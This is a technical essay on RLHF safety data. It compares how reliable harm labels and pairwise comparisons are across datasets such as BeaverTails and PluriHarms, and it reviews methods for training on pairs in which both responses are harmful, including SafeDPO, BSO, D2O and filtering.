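Workers can compare two responses without agreeing on how harmful a response must be to count as unsafe. Suppose two workers would both rate the vague shoplifting tip 4 and the detailed plan 8 on a harm scale from 0 to 10. If one calls anything above 3 unsafe and the other anything above 5, they will label the tip differently, but both will mark the plan as worse.

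Absolute harm labels require workers to agree on how harmful a response must be to count as unsafe. But when two responses are about equally harmful, labeling each one is easier than comparing them. For example, two workers would both label a pair of polite refusals safe, but if they had to choose the more harmful refusal, their choices would be close to random.

### How often do people agree?

| Data | Judgment | Who agreed | Agreement |
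|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, about 320 pairs | Comparison | Anthropic's researchers and workers | About 63% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | Comparison for helpfulness | Workers | 69.00% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | Comparison for safety | Workers | 66.53% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | One overall comparison | Workers | 61.65% |
| BeaverTails, larger release | Safe or unsafe label | Workers | 81.68% |
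| BeaverTails, larger release | Helpfulness ranking | Workers | 62.39% |
| BeaverTails, larger release | Harmlessness ranking | Workers | 60.91% |

Anthropic called the 63% agreement between its researchers and the workers poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because its reward model also did several points worse on these pairs than on the full test set. The pairs included both helpfulness and red-team data, so the figure doesn't describe red-teaming alone. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because training on many workers' labels averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

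The Safe RLHF results support asking about helpfulness and safety separately. A worker who gives one overall preference must weigh a response's helpfulness against its harm, and workers can do this differently. When Dai and colleagues inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. All of these judgments were comparisons, though, so they can't show whether absolute harm labels are more reliable.

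BeaverTails has both harm labels and rankings, and the labels look far more reliable when judged by percentage agreement, which doesn't account for chance. Workers labelled 55.36% of the responses unsafe. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed about 51% of the time, so the 81.68% agreement on labels corresponds to a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.63.

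The 60.91% agreement on rankings is harder to interpret. Workers had to follow the safety labels that Ji and colleagues showed them, so they should have agreed on nearly all pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. If a fifth of the pairs were like this, agreement on the others would be only (60.91 - 20) / 80, or about 51%, when chance agreement is 50%. Either workers could barely rank two responses with the same label, or the 60.91% measures something stricter, such as agreement on the order of several responses. Three responses have six possible orders, so chance agreement on a whole ranking would be about 17%.

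Higher percentage agreement can even come with a lower kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as mental health counsellors, a model's harm judgments matched one expert's on 86.8% of items (kappa 0.33) and another's on 80.0% (kappa 0.39). Most items were harmful, and chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement with the first expert but only 67% with the second.

Agreement also depends on which items people label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for harm labels on prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. People would probably have agreed more often on a random sample.

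#### Both formats on the same items

A fairer test has people judge the same items in both formats, then converts the ratings into preferences, so rating one item 4 and another 3 counts as preferring the first. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this with 612 pairs of images that experts judged for their looks. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for direct preferences and 0.31 for preferences derived from ratings.

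*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) found a larger difference when annotators judged how well vaccine messages suited their readers. They agreed on 57.3% of direct preferences but only 44.2% of absolute scores. Ties explain part of this gap, since they made up 19.5% of pairs under scoring and 8.5% under direct comparison.

Both studies tested how well people can order items, not whether they can spot an unacceptable one, and neither was about harm. So they don't contradict the BeaverTails labels. People may be fairly good at saying that the tip and the plan are both unsafe, but still need to see them side by side to record which is worse.

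Seeing two responses side by side can change how annotators rate each one. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score responses from 1 to 7, either singly or in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different results for 58% of 500 comparisons, and the paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see a pair. An annotator who has just read a detailed harmful plan might find a less detailed tip harmless by contrast. This is a good reason to collect safety labels before showing the responses together.

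### Do experts prefer the safer answer?

*Preferred, Not Safer*, the clinical study described earlier, tests whether an overall preference can stand in for a safety judgment. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from -2 to +2 on several qualities, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant an answer could mislead or was unsafe.

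For about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician had scored both answers. The paper reports how often the preferred answer scored lower, and how often it scored no higher. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time, so direct conflicts were rare. The bigger problem is the 42% of pairs with equal scores. Clinicians still chose a winner in each of these pairs, but the choice alone doesn't show that they thought the two answers were equally safe or equally dangerous.

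The paper gives more weight to a gap between models. Clinicians gave the most preferred model a negative harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-ranked model. This gap is weaker evidence because the models faced different cases. Harmlessness failure rates ranged from zero in general surgery to 31.2% in pathology, so a harder mix of cases could have produced the gap.

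Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' preferences slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (0.588 versus 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better). All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Clearer and more complete answers were often more accurate too, so the analysis can't show which of these qualities led the clinicians to prefer them.

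The clinicians were also choosing the better answer overall, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers chose the more harmful one. The study is good evidence against treating a general preference as a safety judgment, but it didn't test comparisons of harm.

### How stable are absolute ratings?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgments used for RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. In one of their examples, a person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

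The scores come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which built a dataset to study disagreement. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children across borders. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers deliberately took 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels.

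Ghafouri and colleagues searched this data for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They considered three of them equivalent apart from the wording:

| Subject of the pair | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

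The 100-point swing was therefore one person's response to one pair. Across all three pairs, 70.8% of the differences were 15 points or less, and 16.7% were over 30. Without the question about bankers, which almost no one would find harmful, the share over 30 points rises to about 23%.

Some of these differences may be reasonable. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the two reactor prompts differ slightly. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater might see sabotage in one and reckless operation in the other. The 15-point difference between the averages suggests that many people found the first prompt worse.

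Other examples are harder to defend. One person in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these PRISM examples because they were inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

The study also included four pairs of prompts in which one seemed clearly worse, such as a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower, which shows that people also make mistakes about order when they rate prompts separately. Nobody asked the same people to compare the prompts side by side, so the study can't show that comparisons would have been more stable.

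The effect on a safe-or-unsafe label is also unclear. With a threshold of 50, a change from 95 to 60 wouldn't alter the label, but a change from 52 to 48 would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but the dataset has unusually many borderline prompts, where a few votes can decide the outcome.

### Do some groups of people see more harm than others?

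Random mistakes tend to average out when enough people rate each response, but systematic differences don't. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxic behaviour online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained about 27%. Choosing workers by demographic group would therefore do little to make their labels agree.

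Individual habits mattered more. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With everyone's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. If people had rated at random, their own past ratings wouldn't have helped, so this is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the reactor example. But part of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person is, which affects labels but not comparisons.

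*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Some annotators misunderstand the task, which calls for better training and checks. Some read an ambiguous rule differently, which calls for a clearer rule. Others hold different values, and then a developer has to decide whose judgment should count. A majority vote doesn't show which of these causes led to a disagreement.

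Workers commonly misunderstand instructions to judge only the response and judge the whole exchange instead. They might then label a refusal unsafe because the user asked about shoplifting. Datasets also differ in their official rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that BeaverTails can count a harmful request followed by a refusal as safe, while in many moderation datasets the user's intent can affect the label. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because both responses answer the same request.

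Comparisons don't remove disagreements about values. If one response insults an ethnic group and the other gives mildly dangerous advice, two people who care about different harms may rank them in opposite orders.

### Can a model replace the human rater?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge harm, and some of these models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports this level of agreement for 80 samples that three people judged. The kappa between the model judges and the people was 0.74 on whether a final response was unsafe.

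Agreement falls on harder material. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

Model judges also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety judges and found a kappa of 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. The judges mostly showed the same trends when averaged over many responses, so they may be reliable enough for comparing chatbots but not for labelling individual training examples. Averages can differ too, as with the two classifiers that flagged about 34% and 4% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF.

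The GPT-4o-mini judge that Kumar and colleagues checked was too lenient, while the judge in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) was too strict, so no single correction would fix both. Three annotators, all authors on the 2026 paper, considered between 7% and 20% of the responses its judge had labeled "unsafe" to be safe, and they almost never disagreed with its "safe" labels.

People who check a model's labels also make mistakes. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a model labelled responses in various languages, and ten people checked each response in a sample. Individuals matched the model's label 72.6% of the time, but the majority verdict matched it for 82.7% of responses, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably errors by individual people. People matched the labels for simple user requests more often, at 88.1%, which suggests that harm is harder to judge in a response than in a request.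 The PluriHarms ratings covered only requests.

Switching to comparisons doesn't make model judges reliable either. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons amplify unimportant differences in tone and style. Comparisons can also produce cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of reward scores can reproduce all three preferences, because A would need a higher score than itself.

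### Using labels and comparisons to check each other

Labels and comparisons fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | Safety labels | Comparison of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers differ in strictness | They disagree near the threshold | Little effect |
| A worker judges the request, not the response | A refusal may get an unsafe label | Little effect |
| The responses are equally harmful | They usually get the same label | The choice is close to random |
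| Both are harmful, but one is much worse | The difference disappears | The worker can record it |

Labels are therefore better for deciding whether a response is acceptable, and comparisons are better for ordering responses on the same side of the threshold. Collecting both also exposes some mistakes. If one worker labels a refusal safe and a shoplifting plan unsafe, but another marks the refusal as more harmful, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

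Suppose that one response in a pair really is safe and the other harmful, that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the comparison has a 20% chance. If the errors are independent, the judgments contradict each other in this share of pairs:

```
both labels right, comparison wrong:  0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2%
both labels wrong, comparison right:  0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 =  0.8%
total                                                 = 17.0%
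```

In about 95% of the contradictions, the comparison is wrong, and the check catches 81% of all wrong comparisons. It is much worse at finding wrong labels. In 18% of pairs, exactly one label is wrong, so both responses get the same label and the check finds no contradiction. Finding those errors requires a second person to label the same responses.

When several workers judge the same pair in both formats, a developer can also learn why they disagree. If they label the tip differently but all rank the plan as worse, they probably differ in strictness, and a clearer threshold might help. If they also rank the responses differently, they may hold different views of harm, or some may not be reading carefully.

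Most of these checks can't be done with BeaverTails, because its rankings had to follow the labels. To make the two judgments independent, a developer would need to assign them to different workers and hide the labels from those who rank.

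## What can be done with pairs in which both responses are harmful?

Once each response has a safety label, a developer can find the pairs in which both are harmful. The simplest option is to discard them. The developer can also reorder the data by label, use only the rejected response, or supply a better response.

### Discarding them

Kumar and colleagues used this approach to build the PiKacHHU dataset. They had GPT-4o-mini label both responses in 92,840 pairs and kept only pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. That left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

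| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 | 92,840 |
| Kept | 6,962 | 3,969 | 10,931 |
| Discarded, both harmful | About 35,600 | About 2,400 | About 38,000 |
| Discarded, both safe | About 800 | About 42,200 | About 43,000 |
| Discarded, only the rejected safe | About 100 | About 900 | About 1,000 |

Fewer than half of the discarded pairs had two harmful responses. Most of the others were HH-RLHF pairs with two safe responses, which are still useful for training a model to be helpful. The filter also removed about 1,000 pairs that would have been usable with the labels swapped.

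Some harmful chosen responses probably remain. When people checked 100 responses from other data that the judge had labeled safe, they considered 13 unsafe. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses would be harmful.

Kumar and colleagues trained three models on PiKacHHU with DPO. They started from versions with the built-in safety behaviour removed, so any refusals would have to come from the new data. They also tested their own training order, Staged-Competence, which moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. A pair counts as easy if the starting model's answer is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. After each stage, the latest policy replaces the reference model in the DPO loss.

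The harm figures below are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the refusal figures come from the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Harmful responses before training | After DPO | After Staged-Competence | False refusals after DPO | False refusals after Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
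| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

So a small, filtered dataset can make a model much safer with almost no over-refusal. The LLaMA and Qwen models still answered many harmful requests after DPO, so their low over-refusal may reflect a general tendency to refuse little. That explanation doesn't fit Yi after Staged-Competence, which rarely answered harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones.

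These results don't show that the filtering helped, because Kumar and colleagues never trained a model on the unfiltered 92,840 pairs or on a random sample of 10,931 of them. The same judge filtered the data and scored the trained models, which could inflate their scores if the policies learned the judge's blind spots.

Results from a second dataset suggest that removing pairs in which both responses are harmful isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues used the human safety labels in BeaverTails to pair safe responses with unsafe responses to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt. By those labels, none of the 45,175 pairs had two harmful responses. Yet after DPO, LLaMA-3-8B still gave harmful responses to 72.2% of the test requests and Qwen3-8B to 58.5%, far more than after training on the smaller PiKacHHU. The trained models also ranked only 61% to 63% of held-out pairs correctly, compared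 with 86% to 89% for the same models on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are still noisy.

Discarding pairs can also leave few examples of some subjects. If a dataset has no safe response to a prompt, the filter removes the prompt entirely, although the model may most need training on such prompts. In PiKacHHU, malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. After DPO, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test requests from categories that were rare in training, compared with 16.5% of requests from other categories. Kumar and colleagues don't report the mix of subjects before filtering, so the filter may not have caused the imbalance.

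### Requiring a safe winner and a clear margin

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use a stricter filter. They give each response a risk score S, and keep a pair only if it passes two tests:

```
S(chosen) < limit
|S(rejected) - S(chosen)| > margin
```

Suppose risk scores run from 0 to 1, a chosen response can score at most 0.5, and the two responses must differ by at least 0.4. A vague shoplifting tip that scores 0.55 and a detailed plan that scores 0.96 are far enough apart, but the tip is too risky to be the chosen response. A refusal that scores 0.02 and the same plan meet both conditions.

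The second test uses an absolute value, so it doesn't depend on which response is riskier. If a response scoring 0.45 was chosen over a refusal scoring 0.02, the pair passes both tests even though the riskier response was chosen. Setting the limit no higher than the margin excludes such pairs.

Arif and colleagues used these filters to train a safety "patch", a set of 50 learned vectors that a developer places in front of the user's input without changing the model. A safer model wrote the chosen responses, and the model being patched wrote the rejected ones. Some pairs contain two harmful responses because the safer model sometimes writes a harmful response too.

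The patch made the model's text much less toxic. Arif and colleagues call the filtering essential, but their main toxicity experiment tests the patch as a whole. It compares the patched model with the original, the safer model, and an instruction to be safe, so the contribution of the filters is unclear.

The margin test can also discard useful pairs. If a careful warning scores 0.30 and a short but usable hint scores 0.60, the filter drops the pair, even though a model can learn the border between harmless and harmful responses from such close cases. There is more reason to keep them when people labeled them carefully than when an automatic score could easily have put the two responses in the wrong order.

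### Swapping some pairs and dropping others

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, build safety labels into DPO without a separate reward or cost model. Their method first changes the data. As Cherednichenko and Klypa describe the rule, each pair gets one of three treatments:

1. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the program swaps them.
2. If both are unsafe, the program drops the pair.
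3. Otherwise, the pair stays as it is.

The swap matters because SafeDPO starts from helpfulness preferences. A worker who judges only helpfulness may well prefer a shoplifting plan to a refusal, and the swap reverses that choice.

The loss then adds a margin Δ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

```
SafeDPO loss = -log σ( u - Δ × (s(rejected) - s(chosen)) )

u = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] - β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]
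s = 1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a safe one
```

When both responses are safe, the margin term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When only the chosen response is safe, the policy needs a larger gap u to reach the same loss. If Δ is 2, the gradient weight on such a pair is 0.88 when u is 0 and 0.50 when u reaches 2. Under ordinary DPO, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.12.

#### Why drop pairs with two unsafe responses?

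*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains the rule with a derivation that subtracts a penalty C from the helpfulness reward r of every unsafe response. The reward becomes r - C × s, where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. If a shoplifting plan has a helpfulness reward 3 points above a refusal's, a penalty of 10 puts the plan 7 points below, which is the same reversal that the swap produces.

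If both responses are unsafe, both lose 10 points and the gap between their scores doesn't change. As the penalty C grows, the best policy gives both responses a probability close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the order of the two responses carries no useful information.

This argument is convincing for the data they used. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a release with about 27,000 training pairs, lists the more helpful response as chosen. The plan would probably count as more helpful than the tip, so training on that pair would favour the more dangerous response.

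The argument for dropping these pairs is less convincing when workers chose the less harmful response. A real policy always has some chance of producing a harmful response, so the information about severity lost with these pairs can still matter.

#### How well does SafeDPO work?

Kim and colleagues report much better safety with competitive helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, using models with up to 13 billion parameters. In their conference slides, they report nearly 100% safety but acknowledge that this strictness makes the model more conservative.

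Nguyen and colleagues criticise the margin as a heuristic that Kim and colleagues added to SafeDPO without deriving it. Their own derivation weakens this criticism by showing that SafeDPO's exact loss is a special case of their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO). Kim and colleagues describe their objective as theory-driven and say that the margin leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged.

The more practical criticism is that SafeDPO's pull on any one pair can never exceed 1, however badly the policy ranks it. BSO lets the pull grow. If R measures how badly the current policy fits a pair, the two methods compare as follows, with BSO's setting λ at 0.2:

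```
SafeDPO:  R / (1 + R)                  R = 1: 0.50    R = 10: 0.91
BSO:      (R^(1+λ) + R^(-λ)) / 4       R = 1: 0.50    R = 10: 4.12
```

BSO scored higher than SafeDPO for both helpfulness and harmlessness on two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. But its lead in harmlessness on the smaller model was slight, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues set C to 30, so the formula gives a pair with one safe and one unsafe response a starting R of e^30, or about 10^13, and a pull of about 10^15. A cap on the size of each update limits the effect, but such a pair should still far outweigh any pair of two safe responses in the same batch. Both scores fell sharply when they raised λ to 0.6 or more. They take this as a sign that pairs of two safe responses help to preserve helpfulness, which would be a reason not to filter them out.

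BSO keeps the same swap and the same drop, so it offers no alternative for pairs with two harmful responses.

Cherednichenko and Klypa make a different criticism, that SafeDPO damages the model's answers. They compared it with their own method, Suan, on eight models. These are averages over the eight:

| Method | Harmful responses on HarmBench | False refusals on XSTest | False refusals on OR-Bench | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
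|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Models trained with SafeDPO refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with DPO, but their answers were much less helpful. The damage varied between models. Gemma-2 scored only 2.13 for helpfulness after SafeDPO, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%. Nonsense is rarely harmful, so a low rate of harmful responses is weak evidence that a model in that state is safe.

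Suan changes the loss in two ways. First, it adds a margin where SafeDPO subtracts one, so the pull on a pair fades sooner once the policy ranks it correctly. Second, it adds a penalty that holds the probability of each response near its starting value:

```
Suan loss = -log σ( log π(chosen) - log π(rejected) + τ )
            + β × [ h(chosen) + h(rejected) ]

h(y) = log cosh( ½ log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] )
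```

Suan's penalty limits the fall in probability that chosen responses often undergo under DPO. This is useful when the chosen response is good. But if the chosen response is a tip for shoplifters, a developer would welcome that fall, so Suan does not solve the problem of pairs in which both responses are harmful.

The comparison doesn't settle how good SafeDPO is. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings partly on benchmarks that also appear in their results, but ran the other methods with their published defaults. Nguyen and colleagues trained SafeDPO on similar data and saw no such collapse in helpfulness. Suan also let through more than twice as many harmful responses as SafeDPO, so the two methods trade off harm and over-refusal differently.

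### Using only the rejected response

If both responses are harmful, the rejected one is still a good example of what to avoid. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), a method by Duan and colleagues, therefore discards the chosen response and trains the policy away from the rejected one.

Pushing alone would ruin the model, because lowering the probability of harmful text gives it no guidance about what to write instead. D2O therefore has the model write 11 responses of its own to each prompt, and uses their average score as an anchor:

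```
D2O loss = -log σ( average of β log[π(own) / π_ref(own)]
                   - α log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )
```

One bad response among the 11 has a limited effect because the other 10 dilute it. Duan and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1 and tested the method on Alpaca-7B. Models from Dai and colleagues scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each version's answers with the original model's.

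| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | -11.86 | Not applicable |
| DPO on the full dataset | -3.16 | -13.28 | 40.2% |
| D2O | -4.27 | -13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without its own responses | -0.91 | -13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without special instructions for its own responses | 1.09 | -12.45 | 21.8% |
| DPO on the same data as D2O | -2.97 | -11.88 | 52.4% |

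D2O, trained on about 14,000 human-labelled rejected responses, was less harmful than DPO trained on the full dataset of roughly 330,000 pairs. Two people who rated answers to 200 prompts also found D2O's the least harmful. In the last row, DPO used the same responses as D2O and did worse on harm, which supports the averaging in particular, though DPO kept more of the model's helpfulness.

D2O in effect replaces the harmful chosen response with better ones that the model writes itself. Duan and colleagues added instructions, some of them moral, to make these responses more varied and less harmful. Without the instructions, the trained model was hardly less harmful than the original, as the fifth row shows. So the method works only if the model can already write less harmful responses when instructed to.

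The method also takes more computing time, because the training data grows from 28,000 responses to 168,000. The model still lost some helpfulness compared with the original. Duan and colleagues found that using fewer of the model's own responses saved computing time but reduced helpfulness further.

D2O can also push the policy away from good refusals, because it doesn't use safety labels. In the release that Duan and colleagues used, about 16% of pairs had two safe responses, so the rejected response was sometimes a good refusal. A developer who has the labels could apply D2O only to harmful responses. When both responses in a pair are harmful, they could also push the policy away from both, rather than only the rejected one.

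### Supplying a better response

A more direct remedy is to replace the vague tip with a refusal and keep the plan as the rejected response. The policy can then learn from the pair that refusing is better than helping the thief, which it couldn't learn from the original pair. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, refusal rates fell after training on data made up mostly of pairs with two refusals, but not after training only on pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal.

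*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes taking new responses from open-source models and filtering them, while Arif and colleagues get them from a safer model. If the dataset already has a safe response to the same prompt in another pair, a developer can reuse it instead of generating a new one, as Kumar and colleagues did with BeaverTails.

Results from Duan and colleagues suggest keeping a human-labelled harmful response as the rejected one and pairing it with a generated chosen response. Alpaca-7B had a harmfulness score of -2.97 when trained on such pairs, compared with -0.73 when both responses were generated, though the run with human-labelled responses also had more data.

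A test on another model, Phi-3-mini, added higher-quality responses that the model had corrected itself and GPT-4o had checked. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from -15.13 to -15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from -2.16 to 0.78. Once the policy has learned from the rejected responses what to avoid, improving the chosen responses may therefore mainly raise the quality of its answers.

This option has two main risks. The first is over-refusal. If every new response is a refusal, the policy may learn to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. To counter this, a developer can add harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods, with a full answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

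The second risk is that the policy learns the wrong difference between chosen and rejected responses. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the policy can lower its loss by copying the length and phrasing of the first model's responses. Having the same models write both kinds of response reduces this risk, as does using several models for each kind.

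### Scoring new responses instead of comparing old ones

Developers can also train models without fixed pairs at this stage. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, rewards each new response with the product of its safety and helpfulness scores.

This supplies the comparison that a pair of harmful responses lacks. In the earlier example with made-up scores, the detailed plan got 0, a flat refusal 0.1, and a refusal that mentions a food bank 0.6. A vague tip with 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety would get their product, 0.06. That puts the tip above the plan, in agreement with the worker's label, but below both refusals.

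This approach requires reinforcement learning with two scoring models, and the result depends on how well those models recognise harm. If the safety model scored the tip 0.5 instead of 0.2, the tip's reward would be 0.15, which is higher than the flat refusal's. Pairs in which both responses are harmful are still useful because their responses can train and test the safety model. Mildly harmful responses are especially valuable because they are harder to recognise as harmful than a detailed plan.

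### Ten pairs under each option

An invented dataset shows how much the options differ. Workers gave one overall preference for each pair, and a judge scored the risk of each response from 0 to 1. Responses that score 0.5 or more count as unsafe.

| Pair | Request | Chosen response (risk) | Rejected response (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with shoplifting | Refusal that mentions a food bank (0.02) | Detailed plan (0.96) |
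| 2 | Help with forging a receipt | Refusal (0.05) | Instructions (0.80) |
| 3 | Help with a refund scam | General warning about such scams (0.30) | Short hint (0.60) |
| 4 | Help with stealing a bicycle | Polite refusal (0.02) | Curt refusal (0.03) |
| 5 | A shop owner's question about theft | Full answer (0.20) | Refusal (0.02) |
| 6 | Help with pickpocketing | Detailed plan (0.85) | Refusal (0.05) |
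| 7 | Help with shoplifting | Vague tip (0.55) | Detailed plan (0.96) |
| 8 | Help with removing security tags | Remark that some are easy to remove (0.55) | Instructions (0.85) |
| 9 | An insult for an ethnic group | Mild insult (0.60) | Vicious insult (0.95) |
| 10 | Help with vandalism | Short plan (0.75) | Slightly longer plan (0.80) |

| Option | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| DPO without filtering | All ten pairs as labelled |
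| Safe chosen response and unsafe rejected one, as in PiKacHHU | Pairs 1, 2 and 3 |
| Chosen risk below 0.5 and a gap above 0.4 | Pairs 1 and 2 |
| SafeDPO or BSO | Pairs 1 to 5 as labelled, and pair 6 swapped |
| D2O | The ten rejected responses, three of which are refusals |
| A new chosen response where both are unsafe | All ten pairs, with pair 6 swapped and new responses in 7 to 10 |
| Safe-completion training | The nine different requests, but none of the responses |

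Pair 5 is the only one that teaches the model not to refuse a harmless request. Both filters discard it because its two responses are safe, while SafeDPO and D2O keep it. D2O pushes the policy away from refusing the shop owner in pair 5, but also away from refusing the pickpocket in pair 6.

Supplying new responses preserves the most pairs, and one of the four replacements already exists, since the refusal in pair 1 also answers the request in pair 7. But replacing the tip with a refusal loses the information that the tip was less harmful than the plan. A developer can keep that information by adding the refusal as a third response and training on all three comparisons: the refusal over the tip, the refusal over the plan, and the tip over the plan. In pair 10, the two plans are almost equally harmful, so comparing them adds little and may only record a worker's guess.
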